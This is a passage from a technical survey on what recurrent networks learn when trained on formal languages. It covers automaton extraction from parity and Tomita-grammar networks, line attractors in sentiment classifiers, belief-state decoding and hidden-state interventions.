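A model with low logit rank can still be hard to learn from examples. In the noisy parity problem, a string of random bits ends with the parity of a secret subset of them, and this last bit is sometimes wrong. A model of logit rank 2 can produce such strings, but most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random examples. The subset is easy to find if we can query the model, because we can flip one bit at a time and see whether the prediction for the last bit changes.

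Golowich and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. An algorithm that can query the logits after any string can learn any model of exact logit rank d to any desired accuracy. The running time and number of queries are polynomial in d, the vocabulary size, the string length and the inverse of the allowed error.

Real models have only approximately low rank, so a second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, extends the theorem to that case. It measures the average error in the logits over histories and futures drawn from the model's own distribution. An efficient algorithm still exists, but the average error at rank d must be at most 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C.

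Golowich and colleagues found that the error for the language model OLMo2-1b falls only as about 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank, so halving the error takes roughly 1,000 times the rank. Their theorem therefore does not cover this model, as they acknowledge. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model of children's stories, and the result produced readable sentences at rank 4,000. At that rank, a general transition matrix has 16 million entries for each token, about twice the number of parameters in the original model.

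## What have trained networks been found to learn?

Recurrent networks trained on small regular languages can learn a finite automaton that stays correct on strings far longer than those in the training data. Whether they do depends on the data, the initial weights and the type of network. Networks trained to classify text seem closer to a weighted automaton that keeps one or more running totals.

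### Parity: from a tree of prefixes to a finite automaton

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how an automaton forms during training. They trained an Elman network with 100 ReLU units on parity, using plain gradient descent without regularisation. The training set contained every string of up to 10 symbols, about 2,000 in all. The trained network was still correct on strings of 10,000 symbols.

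In one experiment, researchers extracted an automaton from a recurrent network after every pass through the training data. Each training string led to a hidden state, and they counted two hidden states as one automaton state if the distance between them was below 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because the small initial weights gave many strings nearly the same hidden state. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, meaning the network had memorised the answers. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state and the automaton was finite. At that moment, the error fell on strings of all tested lengths at once.

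The four-unit second-order network that learned the fourth Tomita grammar in the early 1990s showed a similar rise and fall in the number of extracted states, so the pattern is not limited to parity or ReLU units.

For parity, a finite automaton that fits the training data is correct at every length if each of its states can be reached by a training string of at most nine symbols. Adding a 0 or a 1 to that string gives another training string, which the automaton also classifies correctly. Every transition therefore switches between even and odd exactly when it should, and by induction the automaton is correct on all strings.

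Van Rossem and Saxe state a more general guarantee that requires training only on all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, but this is not enough. For parity, that length is two. A finite automaton could store the answers for all strings of up to two symbols in a tree and reject everything longer. It would fit the training data but wrongly reject 111. The training strings have to cover every transition of the automaton that the network has learned, which may have many more states than the task requires.

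### Why hidden states merge

A tree already fits the data perfectly, so the training objective doesn't reward merging. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose two prefixes have nearby hidden states and should get the same answer, but the network gives the right answer for only one of them. Because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state, moving the hidden state of the prefix it gets wrong towards that of the other reduces the error.

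Their model takes two prefixes that share N continuations in the training data. It treats the output after each continuation as a linear function of the hidden state, and lets gradient descent adjust the two hidden states and these functions freely. At the end of training, the squared distance between the hidden states is

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), with A = d² − kNs.

Here d is the initial distance, s measures how steeply the outputs initially change with the hidden state, and k is the learning speed of the hidden states relative to the output functions. B is zero if the correct answers for the two prefixes agree after every shared continuation, and positive otherwise.

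The final distance is zero only if B is zero and A is not positive. The condition on B is the Myhill–Nerode test for sharing a state, restricted to the continuations in the training data. The condition on A holds if the hidden states start close together and the prefixes share many continuations.

Small initial weights bring hidden states together, because each step of the network then multiplies the distance between them by some factor G below 1. This leads to a rough rule for when two agreeing prefixes merge:

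N · G^(n − m) > C,

where m is the length of the shorter prefix, n is the length of the shortest continuation (0 in this case) and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. If G is 0.1, two prefixes of length 3 share 255 continuations and the left side is 255,000. Two prefixes of length 5 share only 63 continuations, but the left side is 6.3 million. Longer prefixes should therefore merge more easily.

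The trained networks followed this prediction, since mergers began only above a certain prefix length. Van Rossem and Saxe also found a sharp boundary when they varied the amount of training data and the scale of the initial weights. All the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on 30 strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network remained a tree.

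All 103,460 pairs of prefixes that merged agreed on every future output. This is weaker evidence than it may seem from the number of pairs. A network that fits the parity data must give different outputs after even and odd prefixes, so it cannot give them the same hidden state. The pairs are also not independent, because two groups of about 322 prefixes, one even and one odd, contain that many pairs. The sharp boundary is better evidence for the model, because a network could fit the training data without it.

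Many prefixes that could have merged did not. If the merged pairs all come from the training strings, they make up about 10% of the roughly one million pairs that agree. Short prefixes tend to stay separate, as the rule predicts, and some longer ones may never have come close enough to each other to merge. The final automaton therefore has far more than two states, although standard minimisation reduces it to the two-state parity automaton.

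The model may also explain why the tree comes first. The network applies its update once per symbol, so a change in the weights tends to move the hidden states of long strings faster than those of short ones. The hidden states of two agreeing prefixes of different lengths can therefore move apart before they merge. This happened more often in pairs with a larger difference in length. The average distance between hidden states grew throughout training, so the mergers were not a side effect of all hidden states moving closer together.

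Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on random automata with up to seven states and found similar behaviour. In the example they show, the minimised automaton is identical to the target. Replacing ReLU with tanh also made little difference. These automata are small, however, and the model leaves out effects that could matter for larger ones. It includes only two hidden states at a time and does not account for the same weights producing all the hidden states.

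### Which networks learn the harder Tomita grammars?

Two of the seven Tomita grammars are harder than the rest for most types of network. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared five types with similar numbers of weights: Elman networks, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and multiplicative integration networks (MI-RNNs). An MI-RNN approximates a second-order network but needs fewer weights for the same number of units, because it uses the same recurrent matrix for all symbols and then multiplies each unit by a factor that depends on the symbol.

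For each grammar, the table gives the number of states in the smallest automaton and how many of the 16,384 strings of length 14 the grammar accepts. The last column gives the average number of symbols one has to change to turn an accepted string of this length into a rejected one or the reverse.

| Grammar | Accepted strings | States | Accepted at length 14 | Symbols to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
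| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 3 | an even run of 0s follows every odd run of 1s | 5 | 3,056 | 1.30 |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 | 5,768 | 1.22 |
| 5 | even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 8,192 | 1.00 |
| 6 | numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 5,462 | 1.00 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 470 | 1.75 |

Wang and colleagues trained ten networks of each type on each grammar, and all of them classified their training strings perfectly. Clustering the hidden states with 13 values of k gave 130 automata for each combination of type and grammar. On grammars 5 and 6, only second-order networks and MI-RNNs ever yielded the correct automaton. On the easier grammars, the automata were often highly accurate but had small errors. For example, those from Elman networks trained on grammar 2 were close to 100% accurate, but only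 about 10% of them were exactly right.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of grammars 5 and 6 to the balance between accepted and rejected strings and to the small number of changes needed to turn one kind into the other. They measure the balance by an entropy, which reaches its maximum of 1 if the share of accepted strings stays roughly constant as strings get longer. But at length 12, the longest in their data for these grammars, this entropy is 0.91 for grammar 4 and 0.90 for grammar 6, although grammar 4 was much easier. The language of all strings that begin with 1 has the maximum entropy, and changing the first symbol always turns an accepted string into a rejected one or the reverse, yet a network can recognise this language by remembering only that symbol.

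A better explanation is that in grammars 5 and 6, changing any one symbol of an accepted string makes it a rejected string, so the network has to track every symbol. The automata for the other five grammars each have a state from which no continuation leads to acceptance, and a network can stop tracking the input once the string has led to that state.

The gated networks may have learned grammars 5 and 6 even though the extraction failed. The extraction clusters hidden states by distance, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the states of LSTMs and GRUs may not form separate groups. L* later recovered all seven automata from GRUs with 50 units.

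In a follow-up study, *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by testing the networks themselves. They trained the networks on strings of up to 22 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 28. Second-order networks with seven units did well on grammar 6, but LSTMs and GRUs with 100 units had difficulty. Other experiments extracted the correct automaton from a GRU, so the result probably reflects how easily this training procedure finds the solution rather than what gated networks can represent.

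The 2019 study also used languages with larger alphabets. SP-8 has four symbols and excludes any string that contains a particular sequence of eight symbols, with or without other symbols in between. The STAMINA languages come from a competition on learning automata and have 50 symbols. The networks in each column again have roughly equal numbers of weights, except in the last column, where Wang and colleagues trained larger networks to predict words in English text from the Penn Treebank.

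| Network | SP-8, strings of 26–50 symbols | STAMINA | Perplexity on English (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman | 0.53 | 0.83–0.92 | 113.2 |
| MI-RNN | 0.91 | 0.94–0.95 | 90.7 |
| Second-order | 1.00 | 0.94–0.98 | 93.8 |
| GRU | 0.99 | 0.87–0.94 | 88.0 |
| LSTM | 0.99 | 0.84–0.93 | 84.3 |

Second-order networks scored best on the formal languages, but LSTMs scored best on English. An advantage in learning automata therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary text. Wang and colleagues did not tune the networks carefully for English, so small differences between the English scores mean little.

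### Repeated training and newer benchmarks

Results from a single trained network can be misleading, because training from another random starting point may give a different result. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, trained 3,600 networks, with ten random starting points for each setting. On Tomita grammar 6, second-order networks had the same accuracy from all ten starting points. The standard deviation of accuracy was 15.81 percentage points for LSTMs, 23.85 for GRUs and 26.35 for MI-RNNs.

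These numbers suggest that training usually either succeeded or failed completely. Ten scores have a standard deviation of 15.81 if nine are equal and the tenth differs by 50 points, and 26.35 if they split evenly between two values 50 points apart. The networks were also very small, with twice as many hidden units as the automaton has states, or six for this grammar. The comparison shows that second-order networks are reliable at this size, but it is weak evidence about LSTMs with hundreds of units.

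Dave and colleagues also trained networks on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several kinds and which no finite automaton can recognise. GRUs were the most accurate on these languages. LSTMs and GRUs needed fewer units than second-order networks to get close to 100% accuracy, but on strings of 51 to 100 symbols, longer than those in training, their accuracy varied more between starting points. Even so, at most network sizes, the automata extracted by clustering from second-order networks were more accurate than those from GRUs. A more accurate network can therefore be harder to summarise as a finite automaton.

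The same experiments favoured clustering over L*, which contradicts the comparison by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav. On Tomita grammar 5, L* sometimes produced more than 200 states. Clustering usually gave fewer than ten, but it cannot produce more states than the number of clusters the user allows. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two studies scored automata differently. Dave and colleagues used correctly labelled strings, so an automaton that leaves out the network's mistakes gets a better score. Weiss and colleagues measured agreement with the network, including its mistakes.

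Newer benchmarks cover many more languages. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) trains networks directly to accept or reject strings, whereas many earlier experiments used a substitute task. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs often did better than transformers. Adding the substitute tasks as extra training objectives did not reliably help.

*MLRegTest* (2023) draws its regular languages from classes whose logical complexity is known. Some of these languages only forbid certain blocks of adjacent symbols. Others, like SP-8, forbid certain symbols from appearing in a given order, however far apart they are. This classification lets experimenters relate a network's errors to the kind of memory a language requires, which is hard to do with only the seven Tomita grammars.

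### Learning a probabilistic automaton

A language model has to match probabilities, which is a stricter requirement than classifying each string correctly. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) studies how networks learn probabilistic regular languages.

Such a target is harder to learn when its strings are typically longer. The divergence between the target and the network over whole strings is the sum of the next-symbol divergences along a string, averaged over the target's strings. If the next-symbol divergence is always 0.01 and strings average ten symbols, there are 11 predictions per string on average, including the end, and the total is 0.11. If strings average 1,000 symbols, the total is about 10. A network may therefore have to learn each state's probabilities much more precisely for one automaton than for another with the same number of states.

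Too few hidden units can also prevent an exact match. If a network computes its logits linearly from D hidden units and then applies softmax, its log-probabilities can vary in at most D dimensions, apart from a constant shared by all symbols. An automaton with 50 states over 100 symbols can have next-symbol distributions whose log-probabilities vary in 49 dimensions, so a network with fewer than 49 hidden units cannot reproduce them all. With only two symbols and the end of the string, two dimensions are enough for any number of states. The 48 PAutomaC problems described earlier have at most 23 symbols, so 23 hidden units are always enough for the output layer.

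The network may still need extra units to store the current state. In the probabilistic parity automaton, for example, it has to store one bit throughout the string, even though it outputs only two distributions.

### Weighted automata from text classifiers

Natural language has no known automaton to compare a network with. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore measured how often an extracted automaton chose the same label as the network. They used two LSTMs, one that sorted news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy and one that recognised toxic comments with 90% accuracy.

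The method runs the LSTM on its training texts and records the label probabilities after every word. It then clusters these outputs, without using the hidden states, and makes each cluster an automaton state. Each word has a transition matrix whose entries are the observed frequencies of moving from one state to another when the LSTM reads that word. The final vector contains the average output of each state.

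Rare words make this difficult. The news titles contain 205,927 words, 20,317 of them different, and by the usual frequency pattern of natural language, half of these occur about twice or less. With 40 states, each word's matrix has 40 rows, so most rows have no data. If the missing rows are filled with zeros, a single rare word can set the automaton's whole configuration to zero.

Wei and colleagues instead filled these rows mostly by assuming that the state stays the same, and partly with transitions from states with similar outputs. They also added a fixed probability of staying in the current state after any word, and ran the LSTM on sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or an unknown-word marker. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it, except the third, which replaces the equal probabilities in the second.

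| Version | Agreement on news topics | Agreement on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| missing rows filled with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| missing rows filled with equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| missing rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| extra probability of staying in the same state | 82% | 92% |
| altered sentences added | 84% | 94% |

The automata had 40 states for news topics and 20 for toxic comments. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022), an earlier paper on this work, reports the same agreement rates. The largest improvements came from better guesses about rare words, so the first version's low agreement was mostly due to a lack of data and is little evidence about the LSTMs.

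The automaton's 94% agreement with the LSTM is good but leaves some doubt about whether the two work in the same way. Two classifiers that each label 90% of comments correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on 82% of them, so the automaton does seem to follow the LSTM in particular. But all classifiers tend to mislabel difficult comments, which raises agreement even between classifiers that work differently. The extra probability of staying in the same state also improved the automaton's labels but made its probabilities less accurate. On news topics, the divergence between its outputs and the LSTM's rose from 0.10 to 0.13.

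### Sentiment networks that add up word scores

For toxic comments, the LSTM's output is essentially one number, the probability that the comment is toxic. Clustering the outputs divides the range of probabilities into 20 parts. Another way to describe such a network is to leave the range undivided and examine how each word changes the probability.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types, including Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs, on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then searched each network for hidden states that barely change when the input is zero. They found about 500 per network, nearly always along a one-dimensional curve, which they call a line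 attractor. Positive words push the hidden state towards one end of the curve and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. The output depends on the position along the curve.

Such a network needs to retain its position until the end of the review. To check whether it does, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the update near each of these points by a linear map. If the map multiplies a direction by λ, a change in that direction shrinks to λᵏ of its original size after k words. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, λ was about 0.999 for the slowest-decaying direction, which runs along the curve. After 175 words, the average length of a review, 84% of a word's effect in that direction remains. In the next two directions, only about 17% remains.

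A weighted automaton with two states can add up word scores in the same way. It works like the letter counter, except that the matrix for a word with score s has rows (1, s) and (0, 1). If "great" has score 2, "terrible" has score −3 and all other words have score 0, the state vectors after each word of "great food terrible service" are (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, −1) and (1, −1). The second entry of the final vector, −1, is the total. Changing the lower-right entry of each matrix from 1 to 0.999 adds the slow fading.

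As with letter counting, no finite automaton can compute such a sum for texts of every length, even if it only has to output whether the sum is positive or negative. Suppose "good" scores 1 and "bad" scores −1. A text of five "good"s followed by four "bad"s is positive, but one of three "good"s followed by four "bad"s is negative, so the automaton must be in different states after five "good"s and after three. The same argument applies to any two different numbers of "good"s, so the automaton would need infinitely many states.

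A finite automaton can still do well on ordinary reviews. If all scores are whole numbers and the total stays between −50 and 50, 101 states are enough. But the weighted automaton is preferable because it is much smaller and its two dimensions have a clear meaning.

The sum only approximates what the trained networks do. For the LSTM, the linear map closest to the current hidden state predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. These errors built up over a whole review, and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. This shows that the task requires little more than a sum, but not that the LSTM computes that sum exactly. One Elman network trained on Yelp was an exception to the general pattern because its hidden states oscillated.

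Accuracy on the test reviews supports the same view. The bag-of-words model in the table simply adds up a score for each word.

| Data | Bag of words | Elman | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.7% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

The gated networks have a clear advantage only on Yelp, the largest dataset. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that these networks may also handle phrases such as "not bad", which a plain sum gets wrong. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines this with a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The GRU still had a line attractor, along with other directions in which the effects of these two words faded.

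A weighted automaton can also handle this kind of context. If "extremely" doubles the score of the next word, three states are enough. One holds the total, and the other two record whether the last word was "extremely". Reversing the scores of the next four words takes six states, because the automaton has to count how many of those words are left.

With more than two classes, the network has to keep several totals. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises earlier work in which networks with N classes store their evidence in N − 1 dimensions, arranged as a simplex (a triangle for three classes). A weighted automaton needs N states to keep sums in N − 1 dimensions. If the LSTM for news topics works this way, seven states might describe it about as well as the 40 that Wei and colleagues used.

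### Conditions that favoured automaton-like behaviour

The clearest finite automata came from networks whose target was a small automaton and whose training data covered the short strings thoroughly. Van Rossem and Saxe trained on every string of up to 10 symbols, and an ordinary Elman network learned parity well enough to handle strings a thousand times longer. Wang and colleagues (2018) used about 37% of the strings of 4 to 12 symbols for grammar 5, which combines two parity tasks. They never extracted the right automaton for this grammar from an Elman network. The two studies also used different activation functions and extraction methods, so coverage may not be the only reason their results differed.

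Small initial weights helped in the parity experiments but were not always enough. In 2019, Wang and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs from random initial weights between −0.02 and 0.02. For 100 units, this is about as small as in the successful parity network, but the LSTMs and GRUs still had trouble with grammar 6.

A second-order update made the biggest difference in networks with only a few units. It seems less important in larger networks, since 500-unit LSTMs and GRUs matched their ten-state target automata in every test Weiss and colleagues ran. Dave and colleagues found that giving feedback after every prefix, instead of only at the end of the string, also helped small networks learn Tomita grammars 3 and 6.

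None of these experiments varied the type of network, the coverage of the training data and the initial weights together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. For text classifiers, the task seems to matter more, because adding up evidence from many words requires running totals in any type of network.

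## Does agreement on outputs show how the network works inside?

If a network and a finite automaton agree on every string, the network's hidden states must contain the automaton's states in some form, but agreement does not show which form. In a parity network, the hidden states for "even" and "odd" might form two tight clusters, or they might lie so close together that a small disturbance turns one into the other. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to decode the hidden states, or change them and observe the outputs.

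### The map that agreement guarantees

If a network and a minimal automaton give the same outputs on every input, two prefixes that lead to the same hidden state have the same future outputs and so lead to the same automaton state. There is therefore a map F from the network's hidden states to the automaton's states.

F reaches every automaton state, because each state of a minimal automaton has a prefix that leads to it. F also preserves transitions, so if the network moves from h to h′ on a symbol, the automaton moves from F(h) to F(h′) on the same symbol. This is why van Rossem and Saxe could treat coinciding hidden states as a single automaton state.

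The proof does not constrain the shape of F. For example, a parity network could count 1s in a single unit and apply a cosine at the output. F would then map the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 to even, odd, even, odd, so the two kinds of hidden state would alternate along a line and no linear rule could separate them.

F can also be simple but fragile. In the one-unit tanh network with factors 1 and −1, F depends only on the sign of the hidden state. But that state keeps shrinking toward zero. After 10,000 symbols it is about 0.012 away, so a disturbance of 0.02 can reverse the answer. Without disturbances, both networks compute parity perfectly.

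### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that automata extracted from recurrent networks can be artifacts of how researchers divide up the hidden states. Clustering hidden states is especially risky in a chaotic network, where states that start close together soon move far apart.

Kolen's example of such a network has three tanh units and no input, and it outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 hidden states within 0.01 of a single point. After one step they all gave B, and after ten steps they all gave A. After 17 steps some gave A and others B, and by 50 steps they had spread over the whole region in which the network's hidden state moves.

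Using smaller clusters only delays the problem. One of Kolen's simpler systems doubles a number at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps, and two that start a millionth apart take only ten more steps to get that far apart. When one cluster leads to several others, an extraction method may report a nondeterministic machine even though the system is deterministic.

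Kolen's other example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed while an observer records, at regular intervals, which region it is in. Suppose the point moves 36 degrees between observations. An observer who divides the circle into a right and a left half might record rrrrrlllll on each turn. One who divides it into three equal regions might record rrrrccclll.

Kolen then pools the records from points with all possible speeds. With two regions, each record is a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. No finite automaton recognises this set, because the runs can be arbitrarily long, but a context-free grammar describes it. With three regions, no context-free grammar describes the set. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the difference in complexity comes from the observer.

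The two languages in this example arise only from the pooling, which weakens the example as an objection to extraction from a single network. A single point that moves 36 degrees at a time repeats after ten observations, so a ten-state automaton describes it under either division. When a network accepts or rejects strings, the task also largely determines which outputs to record. The chaotic network is a more serious problem, because distances alone don't show whether a small difference within a cluster will matter later. Kolen accepts that the network's dynamics may not matter to someone who wants only the automaton and discards the network.

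### Casey's reply

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite automaton's task must organise its hidden states like the states of the minimal automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an overview of discrete-time recurrent neural networks, states this more exactly. If the network performs the task robustly, its hidden states must lie in disjoint closed sets with nonempty interiors, so each set contains a small ball around some point.

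Parity shows why a network must keep its states apart to stay correct under noise. If noise can move the hidden state by up to 0.1 in any direction after each step, the network must still give the right answer every time. If an even and an odd hidden state were 0.2 apart or less, noise could move both to the point halfway between them. The network would then give the same output for both, and one would be wrong. Every even state must be more than 0.2 away from every odd state. The same argument applies to any two states of a minimal automaton, because some continuation of the input produces different outputs from them. A single unit with values between −1 and 1 can hold at most ten such states.

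Casey also inferred that noisy networks of finite size can perform only the computations of finite automata. Casey acknowledged in *Correction to Proof* (1998) that the proof of this corollary was technically incorrect because it relied on more than the underlying theorem stated. Maass and Orponen concluded that the same limit applies to a wider range of noisy systems.

Casey's theorem answers part of Kolen's objection. If a network stays correct under noise, the separate regions are a property of the network, not the observer's choice. But one automaton state can correspond to many regions, as in trained parity networks with redundant states, and the regions can have complicated shapes, so clustering can still draw boundaries in the wrong places. Correct answers without noise also don't show that a network would stay correct with it, so noise tolerance needs a separate test, which the fading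 tanh network fails.

Training can produce the required stability. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, found that networks can become true finite automata if trained long enough. They attribute this to attractors, which are sets of hidden states that nearby states move toward. They also tested networks on strings much longer than those in training, and found that a clustering-based measure correlated with the networks' stability.

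### Decoding automaton states

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, investigated how simply a trained network's hidden states map to automaton states. They generated about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states, and trained a network on each. Each training set had 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They made the other half by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted strings, so some rejected strings closely resembled accepted ones. They then ran each network and its automaton on the same strings and trained classifiers to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state.

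Nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Accuracy was generally not very high for either, and fell as the automata got larger. Even a nonlinear classifier with more parameters than it should have needed never fitted its training data perfectly.

The classifier became more accurate when Michalenko and colleagues merged automaton states. At each step they merged the two states whose combination raised its accuracy most, and a few mergers were usually enough to reach 90%. Merging always makes the task easier, since every prediction is right once only one state is left, but random mergers raised accuracy less. The researchers also measured how often the decoded states followed the automaton's transitions, and this accuracy was also high after a few mergers.

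Many of the mergers made sense. For a language of simple email addresses, the method merged two states that both read any number of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. For dates, it mostly merged states that stand for the same position in the string.

Michalenko and colleagues conclude that the networks represent a coarser version of the automaton, in which some states are merged. This cannot be true of a network that is right on every string. For any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so the network must keep their hidden states distinct. Either the classifier missed a difference between the hidden states, or the network had lost that difference and would make mistakes on some strings. To find out which, we can take prefixes that lead to each of the merged states and add a continuation that separates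 them. If the network still gives the correct outputs, its hidden states after those prefixes must differ.

Decoding can also find information that the network doesn't use. In the earlier parity network, the output ignores the second unit, which halves its value at every step and adds the latest symbol. But a flexible enough decoder could compute parity from that unit alone, given exact arithmetic.

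### Decoding belief states

A weighted automaton's configuration is the natural thing to decode. If the automaton computes probabilities, dividing the configuration by the probability of the prefix gives a belief state, which determines the probability of every continuation.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) looked for belief states in Elman networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers. Each network had four layers of 64 units and learned to predict the next symbol in sequences of eight. The training data came from four artificial sources. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols as it goes. No such model with finitely many states can produce the same probabilities as three of the sources, but weighted automata with three or four states can, because their weights may be negative.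 "Quantum" in the title refers to the mathematics of these sources, and the networks are ordinary.

Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from all 256 hidden values to the belief state. The fit was close for every type of trained network and poor for untrained ones. For LSTMs and transformers trained on three of the sources, they also compared the angles between decoded belief states with the true angles. The agreement (R²) was at least 0.99, compared with 0.36 to 0.88 for belief states that took only the last three symbols into account.

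For one source, the Bloch Walk, a network with a linear output layer that predicts the next symbol accurately will almost inevitably have a nearly linear map from its last layer's hidden state to the belief state. The source has four symbols, and its belief state has two free coordinates, x and z, between −1 and 1. The next-symbol probabilities are 0.25 ± 0.069z for two of the symbols and 0.25 ± 0.069x for the other two. In this narrow range, the difference between the logits of the two symbols in each pair is proportional to that pair's coordinate to within 3%. The output layer computes the logits linearly from the hidden state, so both coordinates are nearly linear functions of the hidden state too.

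The FRDN source is a better test. It has only two symbols, so the next-symbol probability is a single number, while the belief state has three free coordinates. A linear map to all three is therefore not a by-product of the output layer. However, there are only 510 strings of one to eight symbols, and the map has 257 coefficients per coordinate, so a good fit alone would not be surprising. The comparison with untrained networks is more convincing, because their maps had just as many coefficients and still fitted poorly.

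### Changing the hidden state

An intervention can show whether the network uses the information that a decoder finds. But the most obvious intervention, replacing the entire hidden state, is uninformative for recurrent networks. Suppose we run a network on u, replace its hidden state with the one it has after u′, and continue with w. The network carries nothing else forward, so it behaves exactly as it would on u′w, and we could have learned the same thing by running it on that string.

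Replacing part of the hidden state can create combinations that no string produces. In the parity network with the extra unit, the hidden state is (1, 0) after 00 and (−1, 1) after 1. We run the network on 00, copy in some or all of the second state, and let it read one more 1:

| Part replaced | State after replacement | State after reading 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | odd |
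| both units | (−1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | even |
| first unit | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | even |
| second unit | (1, 1) | (−1, 1.5) | odd |

Replacing the first unit changes the answer and replacing the second does not, so only the first carries the parity. No output test could have covered the state (−1, 0), because no string produces it. The second unit is 0 only if the string contains no 1s, and the first unit is then 1.

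Another test replaces each hidden state with the centre of its cluster after every symbol and keeps the network running. If the clusters are "even" and "odd", the centres on long random strings are about (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the network still answers every string correctly. The differences within each cluster therefore don't matter for parity. If we clustered by the last symbol instead, each cluster would contain about as many even as odd states, so the first unit would be close to 0 at both centres and the network would lose the parity. Das and Mozer built a similar replacement into training with their DOLCE architecture. They assumed that the correct hidden states form a finite set and that inaccurate weights add noise to them.

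Adding noise can distinguish networks that have identical outputs. For example, two one-unit networks can both compute parity, one linear with factors 1 and −1, and the other using tanh with factors 2 and −2. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 after each symbol, the errors add up in the linear network, and after 100 symbols the sign is wrong on about 16% of strings. In the tanh network, each step shrinks a small error to about 17% of its size. A wrong sign would take a disturbance of about nine standard deviations, which practically never happens. Only the tanh network keeps its two states apart in the way Casey's theorem requires.

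### Interventions on trained networks

A trained network rarely stores the relevant information in one unit. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained GRUs and LSTMs to read between 1 and 20 symbols, then a trigger, and then produce the same number of response symbols. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely. But when they copied both units' values from one run into another, the network produced the right number of responses for the new count in only 40% of trials.

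They then trained a rotation of the hidden state so that one block of coordinates would hold the count, using 10,000 swaps for training and new ones for testing. When the response symbol differed from the counted symbols, the swaps worked better for a program with a single count, which goes up before the trigger and down after it, than for one with two separate counts.

When the response symbol was the same as the counted symbol, rotations worked poorly for GRUs. A general invertible linear map succeeded in more than 95% of trials for both programs. One reason may be that the difference between the two counts equals the single count. Successful swaps therefore show that we can control the network through these variables, without showing which program it follows. A third program reached only 72% and 89% on the two versions of the task, so the method doesn't fit every program equally well.

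Swaps also failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. This suggests that the count is a graded quantity, more like the second entry of the letter counter than like 20 separate automaton states. The training data may also have contributed, since small counts are more common in it than large ones.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, applied a partial swap to a task with finitely many states. A GRU read a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and had to report the combined result, which could be any of 60 arrangements. At one stage the network distinguished only 20 classes of three arrangements each. Each input sends all three arrangements in a class to a single class, so the classes are the states of a smaller automaton. The average hidden states of the 20 classes approximately formed the corners of a dodecahedron in a three-dimensional subspace.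 When Zhang and Li copied only the part of the hidden state in this subspace from another run, the network's later predictions followed the other run's class.

These classes give a precise version of the mergers that Michalenko and colleagues found. Zhang and Li saw similar stages in LSTMs learning all 120 arrangements of five objects. In one run, the network distinguished 5 classes of arrangements, then 20, then 60, and finally all 120. At the five-class stage, it tracked the position of only one object.

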